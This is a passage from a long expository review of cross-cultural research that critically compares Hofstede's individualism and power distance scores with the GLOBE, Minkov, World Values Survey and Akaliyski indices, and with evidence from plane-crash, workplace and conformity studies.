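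GLOBE surveyed about 17,000 managers in 62 societies, mostly in the 1990s, and asked them to describe their society rather than themselves. One of its two collectivism scales, in-group collectivism, measures pride and closeness within families. The other, institutional collectivism, measures whether leaders and the economic system put the group before the individual. Sweden had the highest score on institutional collectivism and one of the lowest on in-group collectivism. This fits a country where people pay high taxes into common funds and rarely live with their grown-up children. South Korea and Japan scored just below Sweden on institutional collectivism, and Japan scored slightly higher than the United States on in-group collectivism.

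The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey to map countries on two axes. The survey's national samples avoid the objection that IBM's staff were unusual. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, national pride, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, trust in other people and political participation. Neither axis is called individualism. The United States scores slightly higher than Japan on self-expression, but Japan is much more secular. In 2000 Inglehart and Wayne Baker called the United States "a deviant case" because its people held more traditional values than those of any equally rich society. They thought the Nordic countries were a better example of where cultural change was heading.

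Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) argued that economic development is a powerful cause of such change, and that a society's religious tradition and political system influence its direction. If they are right, East Asian countries that grew rich after 1970 should have changed a great deal since IBM surveyed its staff.

### Similar names for different things

Scales with nearly the same name can give opposite results on whether collectivism goes with poverty. Poor countries tend to score high on GLOBE's in-group collectivism, while rich Sweden and Japan are near the top on institutional collectivism. Brewer and Venaik found that Hofstede's and GLOBE's measures contradicted each other in this way, and traced the problem to the survey questions. They proposed renaming in-group collectivism "Family Collectivism", because all its questions about practices concern parents and children.

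Even within GLOBE, the same name covers different questions. Managers answered one set about how their society is (practices) and another about how it should be (values). For in-group collectivism, the practices set includes a question about whether ageing parents live with their children, while two of the four questions in the values set are about national pride and the country's reputation abroad. A manager who reported that ageing parents in her country generally live with their children, but thought that its reputation abroad should not matter, would raise her society's score for practices and lower its score for values. The values set for institutional collectivism includes a question about whether people prefer individual or team sports.

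GLOBE asked managers to describe their society, which has an advantage over the questionnaires that psychologists gave to individuals, because a manager does not have to judge whether she is more devoted to her family than her neighbours are. But she has to know how other people live, and she may just repeat what people commonly say about her country.

### Minkov's seven questions

In 2015 the advertising company MediaCom paid for a large international survey, which The Culture Factor (then called Hofstede Insights) carried out. Minkov began revising Hofstede's model with Hofstede, but they disagreed about how much to change, and Minkov continued without him. Minkov, Dutt and colleagues built a new individualism index from the answers of 52,974 people in 56 countries (*A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension*, 2017). Each country's sample resembled its population in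 basic characteristics such as age and sex.

In Minkov's later description, collectivism has three parts. *Conformism* is pressure on people to be alike and to submit. *Social ascendancy* is the pursuit of power and status. *Exclusionism* means granting privileges to one's own group and shutting out others. Each of the seven questions offers two opposite statements and a middle option:

| Part | Individualist answer | Collectivist answer |
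|---|---|---|
| Conformism | Would let people break pointless rules | Would make everyone obey every rule strictly |
| Conformism | Will argue with people of the same rank if necessary | Usually tries to avoid conflict |
| Conformism | Rarely observes religious rules | Follows religious rules very strictly |
| Social ascendancy | Hates being a boss | Likes telling people what to do |
| Social ascendancy | Has no use for fame | Would like to be famous |
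| Social ascendancy | Does favours only for people who return them | Does expensive favours just to make friends happy |
| Exclusionism | Arrives exactly on time | Often arrives five or ten minutes late |

In this format, someone who tends to agree with everything cannot agree with both statements, so acquiescence cannot make a country look both individualist and collectivist.

The new scores correlate with the original ones at 0.75 across 58 countries, and they remove several oddities. India no longer scores above Greece and Argentina, and Portugal no longer scores below the Philippines. Komisarof and Akaliyski find the new ranking more plausible because countries with similar histories and levels of development now mostly rank close together.

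In 2022 Minkov and Anneli Kaasa added 47 countries where they had no answers to the seven questions, so they used three World Values Survey questions about whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified. The resulting list of 102 countries combines two questionnaires with no question in common, and their rankings sometimes differ. The Netherlands is the most individualist country on the seven questions, while Sweden ranks first on the other three. When two countries come from different halves of the list, a small gap between their scores may reflect only the change of questions. Komisarof and Akaliyski want researchers either to show that the two halves are compatible or to recalculate all the scores from a single measure.

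### Why religion, ambition and lateness should count as collectivist

Strict religious observance is a reasonable sign of conformism where a religion has rules for dress, food and marriage, but people can also conform without religion. An employee in Tokyo who stays at his desk until his boss goes home is conforming to his colleagues' expectations, which a question about religious rules won't measure. The opposite error can occur in the United States, where a woman who joins a strict church against her parents' wishes gives an answer that counts as collectivist. The religion question therefore probably makes Japan look more individualist than the United States for reasons that have little to do with ties between people.

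Wanting to be a boss is a stranger sign of collectivism, since Triandis's questionnaire treated "Winning is everything" as an individualist statement. Minkov argues that power in collectivist societies brings privileges, including for one's relatives. Komisarof and Akaliyski object that the questions never mention relatives, so an employee who wants fame only for herself also counts as collectivist. Minkov may still be right about countries. Chinese respondents agreed more than Americans that winning is everything, and people who can't rely on the state to treat them fairly have a good reason to want power.

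Minkov argues that punctual people respect everybody's time, including strangers', whereas people in collectivist societies care less about outsiders' interests. But the question doesn't specify who is waiting, and people may also be late because the buses are unreliable. The lateness question is the only one of the seven meant to measure exclusionism, and Minkov and colleagues conceded that their way of measuring it was "not strongly convincing".

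The usual defence is that a question need only work at the country level. When Minkov and others analysed Americans' answers to the 14 questions behind his full model, including these seven, the questions fell into four groups, none of which matched his national dimensions. Minkov, like Hofstede, does not consider this a problem, because he judges the index by how well it predicts differences between countries. In the 2017 paper, it predicted them better than any other known measure of individualism.

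Part of that success comes from how Minkov and colleagues built the index. They reviewed earlier studies to find the main cultural differences between rich and developing nations, then wrote questions to capture them. Such an index is bound to correlate with wealth and with the many things that come with wealth, such as clean government. The correlations are good evidence that the index distinguishes rich societies from poor ones, but not that "collectivism" is the right name for the difference.

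### The score change of 16 October 2023

On 16 October 2023, The Culture Factor replaced the individualism scores on its website with Minkov's. The United States fell from 91 to 60 and Japan rose from 46 to 62. The two-point gap is tiny. In Minkov and Kaasa's own units, Japan scored 42 and the United States 33 on a scale from −291 to 182, a difference of about 2 percent of the range.

The company suggests two reasons for the American drop. One is that inequality has grown in the United States compared with countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden. The other is that IBM's American respondents were mostly white, while the new sample reflected the census, and white Americans score as more individualist than Hispanic Americans. The make-up of the sample can explain only a small part of the drop. Even if IBM's sample had been entirely white and two in five people in the new one were not, the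 non-white respondents would have to score almost 80 points below the white ones to lower the average by 31. A simpler explanation is that the questions changed. Hofstede had compared how much employees valued free time and training, and Minkov's seven questions include none of his.

Anyone who looks up "Hofstede's individualism score" can now find different answers:

- Hofstede's own website, which his son Gert Jan maintains, still shows 91 for the United States and 46 for Japan.
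- The Culture Factor shows 60 and 62, and tells academics who want the IBM results to cite Hofstede's publications instead.
- Minkov's papers have the newer individualism scores but keep only one other dimension, a reworked version of long-term orientation.

The Culture Factor's page uses Minkov's data for individualism and long-term orientation and Hofstede's for the other four dimensions, including power distance, which Minkov had merged into individualism. It also lists 15 countries beyond Minkov and Kaasa's 102, with scores from smaller studies or experts' estimates. Gert Jan Hofstede told Komisarof and Akaliyski that Minkov's model should not carry his father's name, because its questionnaire and underlying concept are different.

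Two students who copied the American individualism score from the site, one in 2022 and the other in 2024, could cite the same source for numbers 31 points apart. A technical error also brought back an older version of the scores for the first week of March 2025. Readers therefore can't interpret the results of a study that uses "Hofstede's scores" unless it says which set it used.

### The dispute over Japan

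Komisarof and Akaliyski co-wrote their guide to the new scores but disagree about Japan. Komisarof, an American who had lived and worked there for 27 years, considers it clearly more collectivist than the United States. Akaliyski, an Eastern European who spent two years there and has lived in seven other countries, finds it much more individualist than its reputation suggests. He has worked closely with Minkov on the revision. In the article, they warn readers not to judge a country by the people they happen to know.

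Other surveys mostly support Akaliyski. Besides the results from Schwartz, GLOBE and Inglehart, an index that Brett Pelham and colleagues published in 2022 gives Japan and the United States the same score. Beugelsdijk and Welzel, who combined Hofstede's framework with Inglehart's in 2018, put Japan only slightly below the United States. So many different questionnaires are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, unless they all leave out the same thing.

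Komisarof's best argument is that Minkov's approach leaves out the groups that matter most in Japan. It assumes that collectivists are loyal to groups they were born into, such as an extended family, an ethnic group or a religion. Extended families have become less important in Japan, which by this standard makes the country more individualist. But many Japanese identify strongly with a company or a university club that demands loyalty and conformity, much as a clan might. If strong bonds and clear boundaries make a group collectivist, it shouldn't matter whether its members were born into it. Minkov's questions don't cover how hard it is to leave an employer or what colleagues expect of one another.

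The two also disagree about how to interpret American institutions. Minkov and colleagues had cited America's weak welfare system, high religiosity, death penalty and disputes over abortion and gay rights as signs that the country was less individualist than Hofstede thought. They argued that a generous welfare state treats everyone as an individual, while people without one have to rely on relatives. This is plausible as a claim about countries, since in much of the world the extended family is the only insurance people have. But many American conservatives oppose welfare because they think people should look after themselves, which is nearly Hofstede's definition of individualism, so a weak welfare system can reflect close family ties in one country and a belief in self-reliance in another.

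Surveys have shown fairly convincingly that Japanese and American answers about religion, personal freedom and traditional authority are not at opposite extremes among the world's countries. But hardly any of these surveys included questions about whether Japanese employees are as independent of their groups as American employees are, so more data of the same kind will not settle that question.

### An index of freedom, tolerance and equality

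The most thorough replacement for Hofstede's scores so far comes from Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025), in *Individualism–Collectivism*, whose other two authors are Welzel and Minkov. They define individualism by three facets: freedom rather than conformity, tolerance of differences rather than exclusion, and equality rather than discrimination. Unlike Minkov's list of 102 countries, theirs relies on one set of questions, from the World Values Survey and its European sister survey. The paper's supplement, *Online Supplementary Materials (SOM) for “Individualism-Collectivism”*, lists them in six groups:

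| Group of questions | What people answered about |
|---|---|
| Childrearing | Whether children should learn independence and imagination, or obedience and religious faith |
| Traditional duties | Making one's parents proud, caring for them in the long term, attending services, the importance of religion |
| Egalitarian beliefs | Whether men have more right to jobs, education and leadership than women; whether locals should get jobs before immigrants; whether gay couples are equally good parents |
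| Equal trust | How evenly people trust six kinds of people, from their family to strangers |
| Diverse neighbours | Objections to neighbours who are gay, immigrants or of another race |
| Diverse life choices | Whether homosexuality, abortion, divorce, suicide, euthanasia and casual sex can be justified |

The main data came from more than 150,000 people in 92 countries, in the wave of surveys that began in 2017. Ten more countries had taken part only in the previous wave, so Akaliyski and colleagues estimated their newer answers using data from 48 countries that had taken part in both. They also estimated answers where a survey had left out a sensitive question. Nine countries, including Iran, Egypt and Morocco, had no data on gay couples as parents. These estimates were usually good because answers to the other questions in a group predicted the missing one well, but answers to the question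 about gay neighbours were harder to predict.

Countries that averaged high on one of the six groups of questions tended to average high on the others. A single dimension accounted for 75 percent of the variation between countries in the newer wave and 69 percent in the earlier one. This is a much better result than with VSM 2013, but the groups also overlap in content. Homosexuality appears in three of them and religion in two, so a country where most people condemn homosexuality on religious grounds will score low on several groups.

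The trust questions measure individualism by how little a person's trust varies between the six kinds of people, because collectivists should trust their in-group far more than outsiders. Oddly, this gives someone who trusts nobody, not even her family, the same individualism score on these questions as someone who trusts everyone.

### How the original scores compare with newer ones

Akaliyski and colleagues first compared Hofstede's scores with six newer measures. The table gives correlations across 37 countries, with several indices from the World Values Survey combined into one:

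| | Hofstede | Minkov | World Values Survey indices | GLOBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkov | 0.74 | | | |
| World Values Survey indices | 0.70 | 0.90 | | |
| GLOBE | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.83 | |
| Schwartz | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Every correlation between two newer measures is higher than any correlation with Hofstede's scores. The 0.81 correlation between GLOBE and Schwartz is the most informative, because their methods are so different that they are unlikely to share the same errors. The managers in GLOBE described their societies, while Schwartz's respondents rated their own values.

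Hofstede's scores overstate individualism in English-speaking countries by 27 points and collectivism in East Asia by 22, according to the University of Sussex, where Vignoles works. The next table compares his original scores with those on a map of the new index by the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) in Stockholm. The new scores are less spread out, from 27 for Myanmar to 76 for Sweden, so subtracting one column from the other would be misleading. The last two columns therefore show each country's position within each range, from 0 percent for the lowest score to 100 percent for the highest. The original range is taken to run from Guatemala to the United States.

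| Country | Original score | New index | Place in original range | Place in new range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 62 | 100% | 71% |
| Netherlands | 80 | 71 | 87% | 90% |
| India | 48 | 39 | 49% | 24% |
| Japan | 46 | 60 | 47% | 67% |
| China | 20 | 49 | 16% | 45% |
| South Korea | 18 | 48 | 14% | 43% |
| Guatemala | 6 | 45 | 0% | 37% |

Japan now scores nearly as high on individualism as the United States, but China and South Korea do not. The university's announcement lists South Korea among the East Asian societies that "now score highly on individualism", but this overstates its score, which is level with those of Mexico and South Africa. China and South Korea have moved from near the bottom of the world ranking to around the middle. The announcement lists Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar as the three most collectivist countries.

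"Overstate" could mean that Hofstede's scores were wrong in 1970 or that they are wrong now. East Asia has changed a great deal since IBM's survey, when South Korea was a poor dictatorship. But Beugelsdijk and Welzel cite research that found a shift towards individualism in both Japan and the United States, so change alone need not have narrowed the gap between them. IBM did not ask its employees about divorce, which the later surveys cover, so researchers cannot directly test which reading is right. The distinction hardly matters to a researcher describing these countries today, because the original scores are misleading either way.

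Inaccurate country scores can also produce false discoveries. Akaliyski and colleagues used obesity as an example. Americans and Australians are heavier on average than Japanese and Koreans for many reasons, including diet. A scale that puts English-speaking countries too high and East Asian ones too low will tend to make individualism look like a cause of obesity, even if it has no effect.

### Testing the new index against other national statistics

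Akaliyski and colleagues also checked the new index against 28 national statistics that should in theory correlate with individualism, such as the rule of law, press freedom, life expectancy and gender equality. In the countries with both scores, the new index correlated more strongly than Hofstede's with all 28. Its average correlation was about 0.78, compared with 0.62 for Hofstede's.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Hofstede because the statistics are recent and his data are about fifty years old. His scores correlated at 0.84 with national wealth around 1970, but at only 0.62 with recent wealth in this test. Several of the statistics also resemble the survey questions. People who think men make better political leaders will elect fewer women, and the number of women in parliament is part of two of the 28 statistics. Like Hofstede's 400 correlations, the 28 statistics are far from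 independent.

More surprisingly, individualist countries were not more selfish, more competitive or less cohesive. Vignoles said that people in them are "if anything less self-centred". This contradicts a common worry about individualism, but the evidence on selfishness is thin. Measures of giving, cooperation and egoism correlated only weakly with one another across countries, mostly at 0.3 or less, so it is doubtful that any of them measures how selfish a nation is. The result also depends partly on how individualism is defined, because an index that counts tolerance and equal treatment as individualism is unlikely to rank selfish societies at the top. In Minkov's earlier questionnaire, doing favours only for people who return them counted as an individualist answer.

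### Whether tolerance and family duty belong on one scale

Talhelm and colleagues' concept of responsibilism, which involves duties in close relationships, is similar to Hofstede's idea of collectivism as loyalty to an in-group. The new index mostly measures something else. Only one of its questions is about a duty to care for anyone. If the six groups of questions are weighted equally, as are the questions within each group, that question makes up about 4 percent of the score, and the question about making one's parents proud makes up another 4 percent.

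The two ideas could still go together at the country level. Where people depend on relatives for work, loans and care in old age, they have more reason to obey elders and distrust outsiders, and less freedom to live as they like. The new index correlates at 0.86 across 96 countries with Pelham and colleagues' measure of collectivism, which is based partly on how many people live with relatives. Talhelm and colleagues also found a broadly similar ranking of regions.

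Other figures in the *Online Supplementary Materials* suggest that the new index has more to do with security than with kinship. Across 52 countries, it correlated at −0.91 with state fragility and 0.86 with national wealth, but at only −0.52 with the Kinship Intensity Index, a measure of customs such as cousin marriage and living in extended families. Hofstede's scores correlated with kinship even more weakly, at −0.26. The kinship index relies largely on anthropologists' records of traditional customs, which may have weakened since, so the new index's link with family ties today is probably stronger than −0.52. Still, one would expect a closer match if tolerance and loose family ties were the same thing.

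The difference matters most in East Asia. Dolan reports large differences between East Asian and Western societies on the responsibilism scale, while Japan and the United States are 2.2 points apart on the new index. Both results can be correct. In earlier research, Akaliyski found that, relative to their level of development, East Asian societies put more weight on secularism and personal autonomy, and Western societies on gender equality and individual freedom. Two countries can therefore reach the same total with different combinations of values, and a largely secular country can score as fairly individualist even if most people there expect to look after their parents.

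There is even less reason to treat tolerance and duty as one quality in individuals. The engineer with the job offer may think divorce is acceptable, welcome gay neighbours and vote for women, and still turn the job down because her grandmother needs her. Both indices cover about 100 countries, so researchers could compare them and see whether they differ mainly in the secular, prosperous countries of East Asia.

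## Power distance as a separate dimension and as a predictor of behaviour at work

Hofstede treated power distance and individualism as separate dimensions, but Minkov merged power distance into individualism because he thinks both describe the same difference between countries. A separate power distance score is useful only if it adds information to the individualism score, so the dispute depends on the countries where the two scores diverge.

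### One dimension or two

Across the 50 countries in the IBM data, the original power distance and individualism scores correlate at −0.68, so they share about 46 percent of their variation. Hofstede separated them because he thought they concerned different problems. An employee can defer to her boss without expecting protection from him, and a close family can argue as equals. Schwartz's scheme also separates hierarchy from embeddedness.

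Hofstede had a statistical reason too. Rich countries tend to be individualist and to have small power distances, so wealth alone could make the two scores correlate. In his 2006 article on GLOBE, Hofstede reported that the correlation "all but disappeared" once he controlled for wealth. The usual way to do this is a partial correlation:

$$r_{PI\cdot W} = \frac{r_{PI} - r_{PW}\,r_{IW}}{\sqrt{1-r_{PW}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{IW}^2}}$$

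Here *P* is power distance, *I* is individualism and *W* is national wealth. Individualism correlated with wealth at 0.84. If power distance correlated with wealth at −0.65, for example, the partial correlation between power distance and individualism, controlling for wealth, would be about −0.32.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, Hofstede held that differences in values need no cultural explanation if economic factors can account for them. By that rule, most of the variation in individualism needs no cultural explanation, since about 70 percent of it is associated with wealth. Second, if growing richer both loosens family ties and makes people less deferential, controlling for wealth removes what individualism and power distance have in common.

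Minkov calls power distance a "logical facet" of individualism versus collectivism. Hofstede's own analysis of GLOBE's survey of managers gives this view some support. He reduced the average answers to all 78 of GLOBE's questions on culture to five factors. The strongest factor correlated at −0.75 with his power distance scores, 0.74 with his individualism scores and 0.75 with national wealth. No other factor correlated significantly with individualism. Hofstede thought the five factors resembled his model, but the managers' answers combined power distance and individualism into a single dimension.

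### Countries that do not fit the line

The table shows how well individualism predicts power distance. The predictions come from the straight line that best fits the original scores of the 50 countries.

| Country | Individualism | Predicted power distance | Actual power distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 71 | 40 | 68 | +28 |
| Belgium | 75 | 38 | 65 | +27 |
| Japan | 46 | 55 | 54 | −1 |
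| South Korea | 18 | 71 | 60 | −11 |
| Israel | 54 | 50 | 13 | −37 |
| Austria | 55 | 49 | 11 | −38 |
| Costa Rica | 15 | 73 | 35 | −38 |

In 1983, Hofstede wrote that collectivist countries "always show large Power Distances", but his own score for Costa Rica contradicts this. Costa Rica was one of the ten countries he added with small samples, but sampling error at that size would typically shift the index by only 7 to 10 points, so chance can hardly explain a difference of 38.

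Still, a correlation of −0.68 always leaves some countries far from the line. These countries are evidence for a second dimension only if they remain exceptions when measured again. There is some evidence that France does. The Culture Factor reports that French-speaking Switzerland has a power distance very similar to that of France, although Switzerland as a whole scores only 34. The French-speaking part and the rest of Switzerland share a federal government and are both rich, so neither national law nor wealth is likely to explain the difference between them.

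Yi (2026), in *Re-Examining The Validity of Hofstede's Power Distance Dimension*, gave a new 40-statement questionnaire to 1,238 employees in Mexico, France, Britain and New Zealand. The results ranked the four countries in the same order as Hofstede's. On a scale with New Zealand at 0 and Mexico at 100, France moved from 78 in the original scores to 69 in the new ones, and Britain from 22 to 42. France is still closer to Mexico than to New Zealand, though it is one of the more individualist countries in the world.

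Yi instead concludes that the gaps between countries have narrowed and that France and Britain no longer differ significantly, but neither claim is well supported. Gaps on Hofstede's stretched scale cannot be compared in size with gaps on another questionnaire. The averages Yi reports for France and Britain, 124.3 and 120.8, are about four standard errors apart. There is still a small difference between the two countries, slightly smaller than the one between employees in Lyon and employees in Paris.

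Power distance and individualism overlap too much to be treated as independent facts about a country, but merging them loses information about France, Costa Rica and Austria. How much is lost depends on how reliable the scores are. If we accept the alpha of 0.84 for the original power distance questions, about 16 percent of the variation in the scores is noise. Another 46 percent is shared with individualism, which leaves up to 38 percent specific to power distance.

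### Whether people in high-scoring countries accept inequality

Hofstede's definition of power distance has one question, but GLOBE asked managers two. They rated how unequally power is distributed in their society and how unequally it should be, on scales from 1 to 7. Across all societies, the average was 5.17 for how things are and 2.75 for how they should be. Managers nearly everywhere thought power was too unequally distributed in their society, even though they held some of it themselves.

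The two ratings correlated at −0.43 across countries, so where managers saw more inequality, they tended to want less of it. Hofstede's index correlated at 0.57 with the ratings of how things are and at about zero with the ratings of how they should be. On this evidence, a high score shows that power is unequal, or at least that people think it is, but not whether they approve.

Hofstede answered by distinguishing the *desired*, what people want for themselves, from the *desirable*, what they think people in general ought to want. GLOBE's second question was about the desirable. Someone can believe that society should be more equal and still prefer a boss who gives clear instructions. The IBM data contained this combination, since in countries where more employees preferred a directive boss, more of them also agreed that employees in industry should take a greater part in management's decisions.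 Hofstede also doubted that the managers could describe their society neutrally, because few people know enough about other countries to compare. He thought they criticised their own society for falling short of an ideal.

The distinction is a good one, so GLOBE's averages do not refute Hofstede. But the word "accept" then depends on a single IBM question, which asked employees what kind of boss they would prefer, and the index scores the answers oddly. Only a preference for a consultative boss lowers a country's score, so an employee who wants the group to decide by itself counts the same as one who wants an autocrat.

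Hofstede also acknowledged that answers to the three questions did not correlate among individuals. Within a country, employees who thought people were afraid to disagree were not especially likely to prefer a directive boss. So a high score describes a workplace where fear and autocratic bosses are common and fewer people say they want a boss who consults them, perhaps because some have never had one who did so sincerely. It does not show that the typical employee expects unequal power and is content with it.

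GLOBE's measure of power distance is no better. When Hofstede analysed GLOBE's questions individually, the ones about how unequal power is were spread over six factors, so they did not form a distinct scale across countries.

### Pilots and plane crashes

Researchers have looked for effects of power distance in cockpits, where reluctance to contradict a superior can be fatal. Ashleigh Merritt surveyed 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries to test whether Hofstede's dimensions would reappear within one occupation. The dimensions reappeared more clearly when she did not limit herself to his questions and formulas. Her country scores then correlated with his at 0.87 for power distance and 0.96 for individualism.

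These correlations are far higher than the 0.17 that Gerlach and Eriksson found for power distance with VSM 2013. One reason may be that pilots, unlike many students, work alongside a boss. Another is that a wider choice of questions makes a close match easier to find, especially with only 19 countries. Merritt took the result as confirmation that national culture influences cockpit behaviour, but the study used pilots' answers to a questionnaire and did not observe their behaviour.

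The best-known claim about such behaviour concerns Korean Air, which lost several airliners in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell blamed power distance. He argued that first officers from high-scoring countries tend to use what linguists call mitigated speech. Instead of saying bluntly that the plane is too low, a first officer might remark on the weather and expect the captain to take it as a warning, which a tired captain may miss.

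Military rank is a simpler explanation for at least some of the silence. Many of the airline's pilots had served in the air force, and junior crew members could be flying with men who had outranked them there. Gladwell also credited new training with Korean Air's later recovery. If a few years of training can change how a crew talks, the cause was probably not a value learned in early childhood, or else such values matter less at work than Hofstede thought.

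Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, tested the idea across 68 countries. Earlier research, including a comparison of 14 NATO air forces, had found more accidents in countries with large power distances but had mostly ignored other causes. Enomoto and Geisler estimated each country's number of accidents between 1970 and 2012 using its number of flights, wealth, winter weather and power distance. Each additional point of power distance was associated with about half an additional accident over the 43 years. The effect was statistically significant but small. An increase of one standard deviation in power distance was associated with an increase of 0.06 standard deviations in accidents, compared with 0.98 for the same increase in the number of flights.

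Individualism predicted accidents about equally well when it replaced power distance in the analysis. The analysis never included both measures together, so it cannot show whether deference to superiors or some other feature of collectivist countries explains the accidents.

The model itself is hard to believe. It adds the same number of accidents for each point of power distance whether a country has 400,000 flights or 300 million. Malaysia scores 93 points higher than Austria, so it should have had 46 more accidents than an Austria with the same traffic, wealth and weather. It had five in total. The accident rates in the paper's appendix show no obvious pattern either:

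| Country | Power distance | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 104 | 0.8 |
| China | 80 | 2.3 |
| France | 68 | 6.3 |
| South Korea | 60 | 2.6 |
| Japan | 54 | 2.4 |
| United States | 40 | 4.5 |
| Costa Rica | 35 | 25.4 |

These rates are crude, because the accidents include corporate jets and military transports while the flights are only those of airlines registered in the country. Korean Air's 1997 crash in Guam, which killed 228 people, may not count towards South Korea's total. But the eleven Arab countries show how little a power distance score can explain. They all have the same score, because Hofstede gave the region only one, yet their accident rates range from 2.8 per million flights in Qatar to 135 in Sudan.

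Wealth is the most likely reason for that range, and Enomoto and Geisler controlled for it only roughly. They used income per head to represent the quality of airports, maintenance and training. In the countries where they could check, income correlated at 0.14 with investment in airports and 0.05 with spending on airport maintenance. Some of the apparent effect of power distance could therefore come from poorly built or maintained airports.

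### Attitudes and performance at work

Most research on power distance at work concerns less dramatic outcomes, and much of it measures the values of individual employees. Taras, Kirkman and Steel (2010), in *Examining the Impact of Culture's Consequences*, combined 598 studies covering more than 200,000 people. Among individuals, the average correlation between a value and an outcome was 0.18, ignoring sign. Power distance predicted outcomes about as well as Hofstede's other three original dimensions.

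A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in an outcome. If a value and an outcome are both normally distributed and positively correlated at that level, someone above average on the value has a 56 percent chance of being above average on the outcome. The values predicted emotions best, then attitudes, then behaviour, and job performance worst. Personality and demographic characteristics such as age predicted performance, absenteeism and leaving the company better than values did. Values were better predictors of commitment to the organisation and whether people seek feedback.

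Employees report many of the outcomes in that last group themselves, often in the same questionnaire as their values. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements whatever they say, can then make someone appear both deferential and committed. Job performance is harder to inflate in this way, which may partly explain why the correlations with it are lower.

The 0.18 is not directly comparable with the 0.57 between Hofstede's index and GLOBE's ratings, because correlations between country averages are usually stronger. Taras and colleagues also found stronger effects in studies that measured participants' values than in those that used existing data, such as Hofstede's country scores. A researcher can therefore better predict how employees will react to their manager by asking about their values than by looking up their nationality.

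*Individual power distance orientation and follower reactions* covered 560 employees and 174 leaders in China and the United States. Employees whose group saw its leader as inspiring and attentive were more likely to think that decisions at work were made fairly, and this link was stronger for employees who scored low on power distance. People who expect little say in decisions may pay less attention to how their boss behaves. The pattern did not differ significantly between the two countries, even though their original power distance scores are 40 points apart.

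*Employee justice across cultures* (2013) found a similar pattern at the country level, combining 495 samples with over 190,000 employees in 32 countries and regions. Feeling fairly treated was most strongly connected with employees' views of their supervisor and employer in countries with small power distances and in individualist countries. Because the two dimensions overlap, it is again difficult to say which of them is responsible. People in the other countries may mind unfair treatment just as much, but the connection may be weaker there because they have fewer other jobs to go to.

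### Japan, South Korea and China

China, Japan and South Korea differ in their power distance scores, although writers who describe East Asian workplaces as hierarchical usually mean all three. China's score of 80 is near the top of the range. South Korea's 60 is the same as Greece's, and Japan's 54 is slightly below the average of 56 for the 50 IBM countries. Both Japan and South Korea score lower than France.

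The gap between Japan and South Korea is too small to mean much, because South Korea also had a small sample. China, the one country that fits the label well, has only an estimated score. Hofstede had data for Hong Kong (68) and Taiwan (58), where most people are also ethnically Chinese, and both scored well below his estimate for China. If the estimate is right, the difference probably has more to do with how the mainland was governed than with the Confucian heritage all three share.

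The three countries also differ in how their power distance relates to other dimensions. Japan's power distance is almost exactly what its individualism predicts, while South Korea's is 11 points lower than predicted and China's 10 points higher. Japan scores 92 on uncertainty avoidance and South Korea 85, but China scores only 30. An employee in Tokyo who follows a procedure to the letter may look obedient to a foreign visitor when she is attached to the procedure itself, and she might be annoyed even with a boss who ignored it. This is only a possible explanation, since Minkov doubts that uncertainty avoidance is a coherent dimension, but it shows why formal manners are poor evidence of deference.

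The phrase "East Asian hierarchy" also conflates the inequality people see with the inequality they want. A junior employee in Seoul may use honorifics with her manager all day because Korean grammar and manners require them, yet think he has far too much power. Neither Hofstede's index nor the honorifics would reveal that opinion.

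## Experiments, behaviour and public records

Behaviour has some advantages over questionnaires as evidence, because someone who picks a pen or moves out of her parents' home doesn't have to interpret a rating scale or decide how devoted she is compared with her neighbours. Psychologists have looked for individualism and collectivism in laboratory experiments, advertisements, farming villages and census records. The expected contrast between East and West appears more often in these studies than in questionnaires, but it is often unclear why people behave as they do. Honorifics, for example, are weak evidence of what an employee in Seoul thinks of her manager.

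### Conformity in Asch's experiments

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People who did this alone made almost no mistakes. Asch then had each participant answer aloud in a group. The other members were secretly working for him, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. In his 1956 study, participants went along with the group on 37 percent of those trials.

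Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments that used this task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants followed the group on 29 percent of the trials, and the typical effect of group pressure was 0.92 standard deviations. The effect was smaller in more individualist countries. After controlling for other influences, such as group size and the year of the experiment, each additional point on Hofstede's original individualism scale went with a reduction of 0.007 standard deviations. A gap of 71 points, as between the United States and China, would therefore correspond to about 0.5 standard deviations, more than half the typical effect. Individualism had a larger standardised coefficient (−0.35) than any of the other influences. Power distance did not predict conformity, perhaps because the other group members were usually fellow students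 and not superiors.

This is good evidence that the original scores predict something people do, but it comes from few countries. Americans took part in 97 of the experiments, and ten countries contributed only one each. All the American experiments have the same individualism score, so the analysis compares only about 15 countries, and treating each experiment as a separate case makes the result look more certain than it is. Bond and Smith also borrowed some of the scores. The largest effect, 3.20 standard deviations, came from Indians living in Fiji, who were given India's score.

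Conformity in the American experiments declined after the 1950s, but the effect has not disappeared. In a 2023 replication that FORRT's *Conformity* discusses, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader found that Swiss students followed the group on 33 percent of trials.

The Japanese results depend on who is in the group. In 1970, Robert Frager found that Japanese students in groups of strangers conformed less than Americans had in a similar experiment, and some seemed to go against the group on purpose. Williams and Sogon (1984) found much more conformity when the group were friends, with an effect of 3.11 standard deviations, although another Japanese study found no such difference. Hofstede defined collectivism as loyalty to an in-group, but most experiments of this kind use strangers, so they may underestimate how much people in collectivist countries conform to those who matter to them.

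Bond and Smith also doubted that "conformity" was a fair name for the behaviour. A participant may publicly agree with a wrong answer out of tact, thinking it rude to contradict everyone over the length of a line.

### Choosing an unusual pen

In 1999, Heejung Kim and Hazel Markus offered 56 travellers at an airport a pen as thanks for filling in a survey. Each traveller chose from five pens, one or two of which were a different colour from the rest. Seventy-four percent of the European Americans chose an unusual pen, compared with 24 percent of the East Asians. Kim and Markus concluded that people come to like what their culture values, which is uniqueness in the West and conformity in East Asia.

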